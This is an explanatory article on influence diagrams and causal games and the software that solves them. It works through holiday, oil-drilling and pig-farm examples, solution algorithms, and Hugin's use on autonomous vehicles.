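# Software for specifying and solving causal influence diagrams and causal games

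## Influence diagrams, causal games and what it means to solve them

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent uncertain events and one decision-maker's choices and goals, and its arrows show which of these influence which. The arrows cannot form a cycle. Analysts draw these diagrams to clarify a problem, and programs take them as input to compute, for example, the choice with the highest expected payoff. Decision-analysis packages such as Hugin and GeNIe do this for a single decision-maker. PyCID, a Python library released in 2021, also accepts diagrams with several competing agents and can treat the arrows as causes, which matters to researchers who want to know what an AI system has an incentive to do.

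The Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute first used influence diagrams in 1973, according to Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy in *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*. The group was modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf for the US Defense Intelligence Agency, to judge whether the region deserved more intelligence resources. Allen Miller invented the drawing convention, Ronald Howard coined the name, and both signed the first report on the method in 1976, though a later paper by Howard and James Matheson usually gets credit for the invention. At first, analysts used the diagram only as a compact way to specify a problem. To solve it, they converted the diagram into a decision tree, which spells out every possible sequence of events and choices. Ross Shachter published the first algorithm for solving the diagram directly in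 1986. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2003) extended the method to several agents. Preprints in 2019 and 2020 applied the diagrams to AI and led to *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). Where earlier analysts had used the diagrams to help people make better decisions, this paper used them to predict how a machine-learning system will behave when its developers train it towards a given objective.

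### Nodes, arrows and numbers

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* includes a small example with all the parts of an influence diagram. A traveller must put down a deposit on a holiday activity. The activity she would enjoy most depends on the weather, which she cannot know yet, but she can get a long-range forecast before she commits.

Weather and forecast are chance nodes, usually drawn as ovals. The activity is a decision node, drawn as a rectangle. Her satisfaction is a utility node, usually drawn as a diamond, and it holds a number for how much she values each outcome. If a diagram has several utility nodes, the decision-maker cares about their sum. Arrows run from weather to forecast and satisfaction, from forecast to activity, and from activity to satisfaction.

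That last arrow means something different from the others. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents dependence. The probabilities of the forecast vary with the weather, and satisfaction is a function of weather and activity. An arrow into a decision node represents information available when the decision is made. The traveller will have seen the forecast when she chooses, but not the weather, because no arrow runs from weather to activity. Shachter warns against the common mistake of reading the arrows into a decision as a list of what it depends on, since everything in the diagram bears on what a good decision would be.

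*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) uses "diagram" for the graph alone, which contains no numbers, and "influence *model*" for the graph with numbers added. The model adds a list of possible values for every node, a probability table for every chance node and a payoff table for every utility node. Each table has an entry for every combination of values of the node's parents, the nodes with an arrow into it. A decision node has a list of options but no probabilities, because the agent chooses among the options.

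Suppose good weather has a probability of 60 per cent and the forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the weather. The traveller can choose the beach, which is worth 100 to her in good weather and nothing in bad, or a museum, which is worth 50 either way.

### Policies and expected utility

A decision rule specifies what the agent does for each thing it may observe. It may name one option or give probabilities over several. A policy is an agent's full set of decision rules, one for each of its decisions. The traveller has a single decision, two possible forecasts and two activities, which makes four rules without randomness:

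| Decision rule | Expected satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Beach whatever the forecast | 60 |
| Museum whatever the forecast | 50 |
| Beach after a good forecast, museum after a bad one | 70 |
| Museum after a good forecast, beach after a bad one | 40 |

The expected utility of 70 is a sum over three cases. With probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the weather and the forecast are both good, and she gets 100 at the beach. With probability 0.44, the forecast is bad, and she gets 50 at the museum whatever the weather. With the remaining probability of 0.08, the forecast is good but the weather is bad, and she gets nothing at the beach. The total is 0.48 × 100 + 0.44 × 50 = 70.

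The general recipe is the same. Once every decision has a rule, the model has turned into a Bayesian network, an ordinary probability model on a graph, in which the probability of any complete outcome is a product with one factor per node:

Pr(outcome) = product, over all nodes, of Pr(value of the node | values of its parents)

For a decision node, the factor comes from the decision rule. The expected utility of a policy is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its total utility. *Solving* an influence model means finding a policy that maximizes this sum. When there is only one decision, a program can pick the best option for each possible observation in turn instead of listing every decision rule.

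When an agent makes several decisions in a row, it matters what the agent remembers. The usual assumption is perfect recall. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines this as being able to order the agent's decisions so that each later decision has an arrow from every earlier decision and from everything the agent observed at that earlier decision. Shachter calls the condition "no forgetting" and leaves out arrows that a reader can infer from it. But in software built for limited-memory influence diagrams, where a decision may depend only on the nodes with an arrow into it, the same diagram would describe an agent that forgets. Perfect recall also makes decision rules larger, since each remembered variable multiplies the number of situations for which the rule needs an entry.

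### Several agents

In a multi-agent influence diagram, every decision node and every utility node belongs to a particular agent. In an example from Koller and Milch (2001), the conference version of their paper, Alice wants a patio with an ocean view, but her neighbour Bob's tree is in the way. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot see the poison, but he can see the tree sicken and pay for a tree doctor. Before deciding about the patio, Alice will know whether the doctor came. The diagram has no arrow from Alice's poisoning to Bob's decision and none from the tree's health to her patio decision, which means that neither agent observes these things when deciding.

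"The best policy" now has no meaning on its own. Whether poisoning pays depends on Bob's rule for calling the doctor. The standard replacement is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, with πⁱ for agent i's policy, π⁻ⁱ for everyone else's and EUⁱ for agent i's expected utility, the condition is

EUⁱ(πⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) ≥ EUⁱ(π̂ⁱ, π⁻ⁱ) for every agent i and every alternative policy π̂ⁱ.

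*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) illustrates Nash equilibrium with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves three. When both confess, either one would increase his sentence from two years to three by staying silent instead, so neither has a reason to change. When both stay silent, either one could reduce his sentence from one year to none by confessing, so this is not an equilibrium, although both prefer it to both confessing. The only equilibrium is for both to confess. Some games have several equilibria, and a solver can list them, but the definition gives no reason to expect one over another. At least one equilibrium always exists if every agent has perfect recall and may randomise.

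### Reading independence from the graph

Programs can derive a lot from a graph with no numbers in it, nearly all of it by using a test called d-separation. The test shows whether two variables must be independent once certain others are known. One follows every path between the two variables, ignoring which way the arrows point, and checks whether the known variables block it. Shachter gives a small example of each of the three patterns a path can contain.

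In a *chain*, such as stock prices over three days, yesterday's price influences today's, which influences tomorrow's. Yesterday's price helps predict tomorrow's only if today's is unknown, so knowing the middle node blocks the chain.

Repeated spins of a coin on a table form a fork, because the coin's bias has an arrow to every spin. Many coins spun this way do not land heads half the time, so a run of heads is evidence about the next spin. It is not evidence for someone who already knows the bias, so knowing the middle node (here, the bias) blocks a fork too.

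A visitor to a friend's house may have a cold, and she may be having an allergic reaction to a cat. Both have an arrow to sneezing, which makes sneezing a *collider*. Until we know whether she is sneezing, learning whether she has a cold doesn't change the probability of an allergic reaction. Once we know she is sneezing, ruling out a cold makes an allergic reaction more likely. The path between the two causes is blocked until the collider, or anything downstream of it, becomes known.

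Two variables are d-separated when the known variables block every path between them. For example, the visitor notices scratches on the furniture, which a cat would explain. The path from the scratches to a cold runs through the cat, the allergy and the sneezing. The sneezing is a collider, so before she sneezes, the scratches don't change the probability that she has a cold. After she sneezes, they make a cold less likely. If she then sees the cat, the path is blocked again, because the cat is the middle of a fork.

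Two d-separated variables are independent whatever probabilities are in the tables. Without d-separation, they are dependent for *some* probabilities, but perhaps not for the actual ones. In Shachter's example, a player wins a prize if two fair coins match. Both coins have an arrow to the prize, but seeing one coin leaves the chance of winning at exactly one half.

The test identifies which observations are useful for a decision. If the traveller could see the actual weather as well as the forecast before choosing, every path from forecast to satisfaction would be blocked, given the weather and her activity. A program could then delete the arrow from forecast to activity without lowering the best expected utility. If a path remains unblocked, the observation is called requisite.

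### What causal arrows add

Nothing so far requires an arrow between two chance nodes to mean that one causes the other, but Shachter uses an example to show why it sometimes should. An aircraft needs a full tank for its mission, and a gauge shows whether the tank is full. The arrow between tank and gauge can point either way. If both graphs also have an arrow from tank to mission, they imply the same independences. But the gauge-to-tank graph implies that forcing the gauge to read "full" would fill the tank.

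An *intervention*, written do(X = x), forces the variable X to take the value x from outside the model. One computes its effect by deleting all arrows into X, fixing X at x, and leaving every other variable's table unchanged. Observing X = x, by contrast, leaves the arrows in place and updates beliefs about X's causes as well as its effects.

In the holiday example, suppose the traveller follows the forecast. If she has *observed* a good forecast, the chance of good weather is 0.48 / 0.56, about 86 per cent, and her expected satisfaction is about 86. If a hotel fakes a good forecast, she still goes to the beach, but the fake has no effect on the weather, so the chance of good weather stays at 60 per cent and her expected satisfaction is 60. If we reverse the arrow so that it runs from forecast to weather, and recompute the tables to match, the best policy and its value of 70 don't change,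 but the calculation for the faked forecast wrongly gives 86 instead of 60.

A *causal influence diagram* is an influence diagram in which arrows into decisions show what the agent sees and all other arrows stand for causal effects. With several agents it is called a *causal game*, or a MACID in PyCID. The 2023 definition by Hammond and colleagues requires that, whatever decision rules the agents adopt, the resulting network is a correct causal model. In an ordinary influence diagram, a decision already acts causally on whatever lies downstream of it. The causal versions add only that the modeller may also intervene on the other variables. The modeller has to justify this from knowledge of the world, since no program can tell the two gauge drawings apart by their probabilities.

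### Four kinds of question

The questions that people put to this software fall into four kinds, and they differ in how much the user must supply.

1. *What is the best policy?* This needs the full influence model. The arrows between chance nodes need not be causal.
2. *What are the equilibria?* This too needs every number, including the utilities of all the agents. The graph can still save work, by showing which parts of the game a program can solve separately.
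3. *What happens if someone sets this variable?* This needs the numbers, causal arrows and a policy for each agent, because the agents' behaviour is part of what the intervention disturbs. In a game it also matters whether the agents learn of the intervention before they choose their policies.
4. *What does the agent have an incentive to observe, respond to or influence?* The graph alone is enough to find out which incentives are possible. Questions about influencing or responding need causal arrows; questions about the worth of an observation do not.

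The fourth kind is the newest and the one that has drawn AI safety researchers to the diagrams, because someone designing a system may know roughly what affects what long before anyone can assign probabilities. It uses graphical criteria, which are rules that take a graph and some of its nodes and return whether a property can occur there. Everitt and colleagues proved that, for diagrams with one decision, their criteria are sound, meaning that no choice of numbers can produce an incentive that a criterion excludes, and complete, meaning that each incentive a criterion allows arises under at least one choice of numbers.

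The criterion guarantees only that the information has value for at least one choice of numbers on the graph. In the holiday diagram, the criterion allows the forecast to be worth having, and with the figures above the forecast is worth 10, the difference between 70 with it and 60 without. If the forecast were right only 55 per cent of the time, the graph would be the same but the forecast would be worth nothing, because even after a bad forecast the chance of good weather would be about 55 per cent and the traveller would still go to the beach.

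## An oil-drilling decision in Hugin and GeNIe

Courses and survey papers on influence diagrams often use a problem from Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decision Analysis*. An oil wildcatter, someone who drills where nobody has yet found oil, must decide whether to drill at a site before his option on it expires. The hole may be dry, wet or soaking. Before he decides, he can pay for a seismic sounding, which gives a picture of the rock below but does not establish with certainty whether it holds oil. He therefore makes two decisions in sequence, whether to test and whether to drill, and the second can depend on the test result. The problem is small enough to solve on paper and compare with a program's answer.

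The figures, in thousands of dollars, come from Harvard's *Unit IV Case Study*, a teaching sheet adapted from Raiffa. After the cost of drilling, the wildcatter loses 70 on a dry hole, gains 50 on a wet one and gains 200 on a soaking one. If he doesn't drill, he gets nothing. The sounding costs 10 and has three possible results: no structure (a bad sign), an open structure (middling) and a closed structure (a very good sign). Each entry below is the probability that a given state of the oil and a given result occur together.

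| | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wet | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Soaking | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

### The answer by hand

Drilling without a test is worth 0.5 × (−70) + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 20, so an untested site is already a decent gamble. To evaluate the test, we do the same sum for each column of the table:

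- no structure: 0.30 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.02 × 200 = −12.5
- open structure: 0.15 × (−70) + 0.12 × 50 + 0.08 × 200 = 11.5
- closed structure: 0.05 × (−70) + 0.09 × 50 + 0.10 × 200 = 21

These figures already include the probability of each test result. Dividing them by the column totals gives the wildcatter's expected payoff from drilling once he knows the result, which is −30.5 for no structure, 32.9 for an open structure and 87.5 for a closed one. Both sets of figures lead to the same decision, that he should drill if the structure is open or closed and not drill if there is none. The expected payoff of this plan is 11.5 + 21 = 32.5, or 22.5 after he pays for the test, which is 2.5 more than he would expect from drilling without testing.

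Before subtracting its price, the sounding is therefore worth 32.5 − 20 = 12.5. All of that value comes from the first column, because he doesn't drill when the sounding shows no structure. This saves him 12.5, averaged over all three possible results. If it shows an open or closed structure, he drills, as he would have without the sounding. If the seismic crew charged more than 12.5, he should drill without calling them.

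No test could be worth more than knowing how much oil there is. With that knowledge, he would drill only on wet or soaking ground, for an expected payoff of 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 55. His expected payoff without any test is 20, so perfect information is worth 55 − 20 = 35. Adding an arrow from the oil to the drilling decision and solving the diagram again in a program raises the value by only 32.5. This is also correct, but it is measured from 22.5, the value of the original diagram, which already includes the seismic test.

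The analysis so far assumes that losing a dollar lowers the wildcatter's utility by as much as gaining a dollar raises it. Harvard's sheet then gives him 100 in assets and describes his attitudes to three gambles. He would barely be willing to accept an even chance of losing 100 or gaining 300. He would swap an even chance of gaining 300 or nothing for a certain 100, and he would pay 60 to be rid of an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. If we set the utility of losing 100 at 0 and of gaining 300 at 1, these answers imply utilities of 0.25 for losing 60, 0.5 for no change, and 0.75 for gaining 100.

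Joining the five points with straight lines gives an expected utility of 0.456 for drilling untested, 0.495 for testing and then drilling only on a closed structure, and 0.5 for doing nothing, so doing nothing is the best plan. But a smooth risk-averse curve through the same points runs slightly above the lines, and adding just 0.01 to every value read off the lines makes testing the best plan again. A program would report a best plan in both cases, but the result would depend on utilities between the five points, which the wildcatter has not specified.

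### Drawing the diagram

Bielza and colleagues draw the problem with two decisions, Test and Drill, and two chance nodes, Oil and Seismic result. Arrows run from Test and Oil to Seismic result, and from Seismic result to Drill. One utility node holds the cost of the test and depends only on Test. Another holds the payoff from drilling and depends on Drill and Oil. The program adds the two utilities, which is correct if utility is measured in money but wrong for the risk-averse wildcatter, whose utility for losing 80 is not the sum of his utilities for losing 70 and losing 10. His diagram needs a single utility node with arrows from Test, Drill and Oil.

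The result node needs the probability of each result *given* the state of the oil. SAS's *The DTREE Procedure*, documentation for a decision-tree program, lists these for the same problem:

| | No structure | Open structure | Closed structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Soaking | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A geologist can supply numbers in this form because it follows the direction of cause and effect. A decision tree follows the order in which the wildcatter learns things, so it needs the probability of each test result and the probability of oil given that result. Someone has to calculate these before drawing the tree, whereas the solver calculates them from an influence diagram.

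A tree does handle one case more simply than the diagram. When the wildcatter skips the test, the tree's branch has no test result, but the diagram's result node must still have a value. *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (Jensen and Nielsen, 2013) describes the usual remedy, which is to give the node an extra "no test" state that has probability 1 when he doesn't test and 0 when he does. A script for this problem in the code repository of GeneNetwork, a genetics database, calls this state "NoResult".

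The remedy wastes space, because two options for Test, four results, two options for Drill and three states of the oil make 48 combinations, half of which cannot happen. Bielza and colleagues give a worse case, in which a utility company chooses between two types of nuclear reactor and may first test the components of one. The decision tree has 21 scenarios, while the influence diagram, padded in the same way, expands to 144. Jensen and Nielsen add that the diagram becomes almost unreadable when there are more than two tests that can be done in any order.

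### Solving the diagram without the tree

Many programs still turn the diagram into a decision tree and solve that, according to Bielza and colleagues. The alternatives work directly on the tables. The easiest to follow is variable elimination, which removes the variables one at a time until only a number is left. The program removes a chance node by summing over its values and a decision node by taking the maximum over its options. Weidl (2023), in *Influence Diagrams*, a set of lecture slides based on Hugin's own training course, writes the whole calculation for the wildcatter as one expression. With T for Test, S for the seismic result, D for Drill and O for Oil, it is

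max over T of [ U(T) + sum over S of max over D of sum over O of P(O) × P(S | O, T) × U(D, O) ]

Reading from the inside out, the program goes through these steps:

| Step | If he tests | If he doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over Oil, for the option "drill" | none −12.5; open 11.5; closed 21 | 20 |
| Take the maximum over Drill ("don't drill" gives 0) | none 0; open 11.5; closed 21 | 20 |
| Sum over the seismic result | 32.5 | 20 |
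| Add the cost of the test | 22.5 | 20 |
| Take the maximum over Test | 22.5 | |

At each maximum, the program records the option that gives it. Together these records form the policy, which is to test and then drill unless the test shows no structure. The numbers in the first row are the same column sums as before. The program does not need to divide them by the probability of the result, since this would not change which option has the larger value.

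The order of the steps matters because it encodes what the wildcatter knows at each point. If the program took the maximum over Drill before summing over Oil, it would pick the best option separately for dry, wet and soaking ground, as though he could see the oil, and would get 55 before any test cost. If it summed over the seismic result before taking the maximum over Drill, it would get the value of paying for the test and then ignoring it, which is 20 − 10 = 10. The program should therefore work backwards through the order of events, starting with the variables that nobody observes, then the last decision, then whatever the agent learned just before it, and so on.

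Shachter's 1986 algorithm, published in *Evaluating Influence Diagrams*, reaches the same answer by shrinking the diagram. A chance node can be removed once it points only to a utility node, because the program can then replace the utility by its average. Oil also points to the seismic result at first, so the program reverses that arrow using Bayes' rule. The result node now holds the column totals 0.41, 0.35 and 0.24, and Oil holds the probabilities of dry, wet and soaking given each result, for example 0.21, 0.38 and 0.42 after a closed structure. Oil also gains an arrow from Test, because reversing an arrow gives each of its two nodes the other's parents.

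Oil can now be removed, leaving expected payoffs from drilling of −30.5, 32.9 and 87.5 after the three seismic results, and 20 without a test. Removing Drill replaces the −30.5 with 0. Averaging over the seismic results gives 32.5, and the last decision is removed by choosing between 32.5 − 10 with the test and 20 without it. Arc reversal therefore automates a calculation that an analyst has to do by hand before drawing a decision tree.

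Hugin uses a third method, the strong junction tree, which Nilsson (2013) credits to work by Jensen and colleagues in 1994. Madsen and Kjærulff outline how it works in *Applications of HUGIN to Diagnosis and Control of Autonomous Vehicles*. The program drops the directions of the arrows and links any two nodes that share a child. It then adds links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. This produces overlapping groups of fully linked nodes, called cliques, which the program arranges in a tree. Each clique has a table of probabilities and one of utilities. The program passes smaller tables between neighbouring cliques, covering the variables they share, and computes these with the same sums and maxima as above. The tree is "strong" if its construction respects the order of observations and decisions.

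Junction trees help when a large model breaks up into many small cliques, because the amount of computation depends on the size of the clique tables rather than the number of possible histories. The wildcatter's problem is too small to show this. Summing out Oil connects the other three variables, so Weidl's junction tree is a single clique containing all four.

Once a program has the policy, it can also compute the probabilities of future events. Under the best plan, the wildcatter drills with probability 0.59. His probability of drilling a dry hole is 0.20, compared with 0.50 if he drills without testing, but he also has a 0.11 probability of not drilling when there is oil.

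### The two programs

Hugin has a graphical interface and a separate calculation engine, which other software can call from C, C++, Java or Visual Basic, according to Madsen and Kjærulff. The user draws and edits the model in one mode and runs it in another. Uusitalo's *Introduction to Hugin Software (with Exercises)* (2006) explains that in the second mode, a decision node displays the expected utility of every option, given everything the user has entered so far. This is more useful than a bare recommendation because the user can see how close the decision is. For the wildcatter, the node should show 22.5 beside 20 once the program has found the best drilling rule.

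The user can also work out the value of information from the same display with a little arithmetic. In an exercise by Uusitalo, the user decides whether to take an umbrella and may first hear a forecast. The probability of rain is 0.4. The forecast predicts rain on 70 per cent of rainy days and 20 per cent of dry days. Without a forecast, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 23.7 and leaving it has one of −40. If the user sets the forecast to "rain", taking it is still better. If the user sets it to "no rain", taking the umbrella has an expected utility of −0.4 and leaving it has one of −20. Neither forecast changes the decision, so the forecast has no value, for the same reason that two of the three seismic results had no value to the wildcatter.

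Hugin does not allow continuous variables in any network with decisions or utilities, according to its manual as quoted by Uusitalo. The modeller must therefore divide a quantity such as barrels of oil into a few categories. In the wildcatter's problem, the categories are already given as dry, wet and soaking. In other problems the modeller must choose the cut-off points, and the best policy may depend on them.

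GeNIe is the Windows interface to SMILE, a C++ library that does the computing. Druzdzel (1999) describes both programs in *SMILE*, a year after his laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh released them. They already accepted several decision and utility nodes, and SMILE could compute the value of information. It also had what Druzdzel calls relevance reasoning, where the user marks some nodes as targets. A special node could combine several utilities, but at that time only as a weighted sum, which would not have helped the risk-averse wildcatter. Because SMILE is separate from GeNIe, developers can build their own interfaces to it. A medical group in Białystok built one for liver disorders that ranks possible diagnoses based on the symptoms and risk factors a doctor enters.

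Both programs are now commercial products. The Pittsburgh software was first released free for research, teaching and personal use, and BayesFusion now develops and sells applications built on it, according to the University of Pittsburgh's page *BayesFusion, LLC*. The reseller SoftwareOne lists SMILE with wrappers for Java, .NET and Python. Hugin has a free demonstration version with restricted functions and user rights, according to the online tutorial *Intro to BNs*. People who prefer to work entirely in Python can use the pyAgrum library. Its documentation page *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* covers both ordinary and limited-memory diagrams.

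### Faked results and other players

If a diagram's arrows are causal, a user can compute the effect of an intervention by editing the diagram. Suppose the seller of the site bribes the seismic crew to report a closed structure whatever they find. A user can represent this in a program in three ways, each of which gives a different answer.

If the wildcatter knows nothing of the bribe, the correct method is first to solve the original diagram and fix his policy by turning both decisions into chance nodes that follow it. The user then deletes the arrows into the seismic result and sets it to "closed". The wildcatter still tests and drills, but the oil keeps its original probabilities, so his expected payoff is 20 − 10 = 10. Entering "closed structure" as an observation is wrong because the program then updates its probabilities for the oil and gives an expected payoff of 87.5 − 10 = 77.5.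 If the user instead deletes the arrows and solves the diagram again without fixing the policy, the program finds the best policy for a wildcatter who knows the result is worthless. He skips the test and drills, for an expected payoff of 20, so not knowing about the bribe costs him 10.

Opponents are harder to model, because an influence diagram has one decision-maker. Jensen and Nielsen work around this in a simplified game of poker. The decision nodes are the player's own card changes and his final choice to call or fold. His opponent's moves are chance nodes, and their tables state how he believes she plays, including how often she bluffs. A program can then find his best reply to that style of play, but the result need not be a Nash equilibrium, because her play is fixed and doesn't respond to his. One could draw a second diagram from her side and solve the two in turn, copying each player's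 new policy into the other's model, but this process may cycle without settling. Limited-memory diagrams, which Hugin also accepts, relax the assumption of a single decision-maker. Lauritzen and Nilsson, who introduced them, suggest using them where several people decide, but those people would have to be a team, because the diagram still has one total utility to maximize.

The arrows in the poker game are also enough for a program to work out which information matters to a decision. When the player decides whether to call, he remembers three hands of his own, but a d-separation analysis shows that the first two no longer matter. The number of cards he changed the second time does matter, even though it can't affect his opponent's hand, because she saw it before she decided to call. If he changed none, she may have suspected a straight, so her call suggests that she has a good hand.

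The same kind of analysis can be too cautious. In the wildcatter's diagram, it keeps the Test decision as relevant to drilling, although the seismic result has a "no test" state and so already reveals whether he tested. The analysis misses this because it uses only the diagram's arrows, not its probabilities.

### Hugin aboard autonomous vehicles

Madsen and Kjærulff describe ADVOCATE II, a European Commission project that used Hugin for decisions of this kind inside working machines. Its eight partners, from five countries, included the company that makes Hugin, where Madsen worked. The project built systems that diagnose faults on unmanned vehicles and recommend responses. The usual response was to abort the mission, which is very expensive, and the partners wanted a better one.

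Three vehicles had Hugin models. The DeepC, from the German company ATLAS Elektronik, was an underwater vehicle for missions of up to 60 hours that used sonar to avoid obstacles. Its model assessed whether the sonar image was reliable enough to use and determined what to do if it was not. The other two models diagnosed the causes of energy problems in Ifremer's VORTEX, an underwater vehicle from the French marine institute, and the University of Alcalá's BART, a ground surveillance vehicle.

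On each vehicle, a piloting module supplied sensor data to a module containing the Hugin model. The model returned probabilities for the possible faults and expected utilities for the possible responses. A separate decision module collected advice from this module and from others that used different AI techniques, asked a human operator for confirmation where necessary, and produced a recovery plan. To compare recommendations from the different modules, the partners put the expected utilities on a common scale.

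The VORTEX model distinguishes ten root causes of high energy consumption, such as an old battery, strong currents or an object in the vehicle's way. It takes in twenty measurements and pieces of background information and chooses among nine types of action, from reducing speed to moving back and forth to get free of an obstacle. The vehicle experts knew little about influence diagrams and rarely met the modellers, so Madsen and Kjærulff had them work in more familiar formats, first drawing up a hierarchy of possible causes and then a table of the symptoms and possible remedies for each cause. The modellers built the graph from this information.

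Ordinary influence diagrams were out of the question for two of the three vehicles. Perfect recall enlarges the decision rules, and the clique tables grow with them. Madsen and Kjærulff compared the total number of entries in these tables with the number needed if each decision depends only on the nodes with an arrow into it:

| Vehicle | Chance nodes | Decisions | Numbers to specify | Entries with perfect recall | Entries with limited memory |
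|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepC | 121 | 3 | 3,556 | over 4.29 billion | 108,841 |
| VORTEX | 57 | 9 | 3,475 | over 4.29 billion | 26,099 |
| BART | 49 | 6 | 901 | 14,017,742 | 39,322 |

The vehicles carried standard 32-bit computers, which could not have held the first two models in their perfect-recall form. Perfect recall also described the VORTEX problem poorly. An influence diagram needs its decisions in a fixed order, but the nine actions had no natural order, except that the battery test had to come before battery replacement.

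The modellers saved more space on the DeepC by deliberately leaving out the arrows from the three measures of image quality to the recovery decision. Instead, the system enters each new set of measurements as evidence and solves the whole diagram again, with the next two time steps included. A sonar image takes eight seconds to analyse, so the solver has to run repeatedly during a mission, but on a much smaller model.

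In trials, the DeepC model assessed image quality correctly for 88.4 per cent of 1,048 sonar images from a test pond in Bremen. The sample is solid, but the result measures the diagnosis and is little evidence of whether the recommended manoeuvres were good. The BART figure of 93.4 per cent is weaker evidence because it comes from 36 cases that the project wrote by hand to resemble driving on the Alcalá campus. No whole number of correct answers out of 36 gives 93.4 per cent, so the score must involve partial credit or averaging that Madsen and Kjærulff don't explain. There were no data from real VORTEX missions, and they considered the simulated data too poor for a proper validation.

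## A pig farm and the cost of larger diagrams

A pig breeder's problem, much smaller than the vehicle models, shows why perfect recall makes the tables so large. The breeder must decide each month whether to treat a pig for a disease. Lauritzen and Nilsson used this example to introduce limited-memory influence diagrams in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). They made up the figures, but more realistic versions of the problem had prompted the work.

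### The breeder's problem

The breeder keeps a pig for four months and then sells it. A healthy pig fetches 1,000 Danish kroner as a breeding animal, and an ill one fetches 300 for slaughter. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and may give it an injection, which costs 100 kroner. The test is positive for 80 per cent of ill pigs and 10 per cent of healthy ones. The pig is ill in the first month with probability 0.10, and after that its health changes from month to month:

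| | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy pig is ill next month | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ill pig is still ill next month | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The pig's true health, which the breeder never observes, has a chance node in each of the four months. Each of the first three months also has a test result, a decision and a utility node for the cost of the injection. In those months, health has arrows to the test result and to the next month's health, which also depends on the decision. A final utility node holds the sale price.

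The arrows into the decisions depend on his records. If he keeps a file on every pig, each decision has arrows from all the tests so far and all the earlier decisions, an arrangement called perfect recall. If he keeps no files, he knows only the pig's age and this month's test result, so the only arrow into each decision comes from the current test.

The third month's decision is easy to work out by hand. An injection in that month lowers the chance that the pig is ill at the sale by 0.1 if it is healthy and by 0.4 if it is ill. Since illness takes 700 kroner off the price, the injection is worth 70 kroner for a healthy pig and 280 for an ill one. It costs 100 kroner, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the pig is ill is above one in seven. Early injections are worth much less, because a healthy pig has time to fall ill again and an ill one can still be treated later. If the breeder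 injects after every positive test in months two and three, an injection in the first month is worth at most about 82 kroner, even for a pig that is certainly ill.

Lauritzen and Nilsson give the expected payoffs of several policies:

| Policy | Expected payoff (kroner) |
|---|---|
| Always inject | 586 |
| Toss a coin each month | 644 |
| Never inject | 669 |
| Inject after a positive test, in every month | 718 |
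| Best without files: the same, but never in the first month | 727 |
| Best with files | 729 |

The files are therefore worth between two and three kroner a pig. If they cost more than that to keep, the breeder should do without them.

With files, the best policy never injects in the first month and injects in the second only if both tests so far were positive. For the third month, the paper's rule is to inject if the third test is positive or if the first two both were. This must be a slip, since the policy with that rule is worth only 726, less than the best one without files. The value of 729 belongs to the policy that injects in the third month if the second or third test was positive. For example, if the results are negative, positive and negative and the pig has had no injection, Bayes' rule gives a 0.32 probability that it is ill. That is well above one in seven, so the pig should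 be injected, but the paper's rule would not inject it. A script in GeneNetwork's code repository checks a solver's output for this example against the published results, but it checks only the value for the version with files, so it would not reveal the slip.

### Counting decision rules

The number of deterministic rules for a decision is the number of options raised to the power of the number of situations the agent may observe. Without files, each decision has two options and two situations, which gives 2² = 4 rules: always inject, never inject, follow the test, or do the opposite. Three such decisions give 4³ = 64 policies.

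If the breeder keeps files, he knows three test results and two earlier decisions when he makes the third decision. These five yes-or-no facts give 2⁵ = 32 possible situations, so there are 2³² possible rules for that decision, about 4.3 billion. The second decision has 8 situations and 256 rules, and the first has 2 situations and 4 rules. Multiplying the three numbers of rules gives 2⁴² policies, about 4.4 trillion.

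A solver doesn't have to list them. With perfect recall, it can work backwards as in the wildcatter's problem, making one comparison in each of the 32 + 8 + 2 = 42 situations. But each further month adds two facts to the file and multiplies the number of situations at the last decision by four. With twelve visits, that decision alone would have 2²³ situations, about 8.4 million, and a program would need enough memory to store a choice for each one just to record the answer.

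Without files, the twelve decisions have only 24 situations in total, but the program can no longer solve them one at a time. When the breeder has a complete file, he learns nothing more about the pig from knowing his earlier decision rules, but without one, the chance that a pig with a positive test is ill depends on how he treats pigs in earlier months. The best rule for month three may therefore depend on the rules for months one and two, and whether it is worth injecting in those months depends on what he will do in month three. A program may now have to search through the 4¹² (nearly 17 million) policies.

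### Treewidth

Evaluating even a single policy can take a lot of computation. The amount depends on how densely the diagram's nodes are connected, which treewidth measures, rather than on the number of policies. Treewidth is computed by forming cliques as for a junction tree, with links added so that the largest clique is as small as possible. It equals the number of nodes in that clique minus one. If every variable has *k* values and the treewidth is *w*, the largest table has *k* to the power of *w* + 1 entries.

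In the pig farm without files, the largest cliques have three nodes, such as this month's health, this month's decision and next month's health. The treewidth is two and the largest table has eight entries, however many months the model covers. With files, all the tests and decisions end up in one clique. This clique has at least 6 nodes for three visits and at least 24 for twelve, and a table for 24 nodes has almost 17 million entries.

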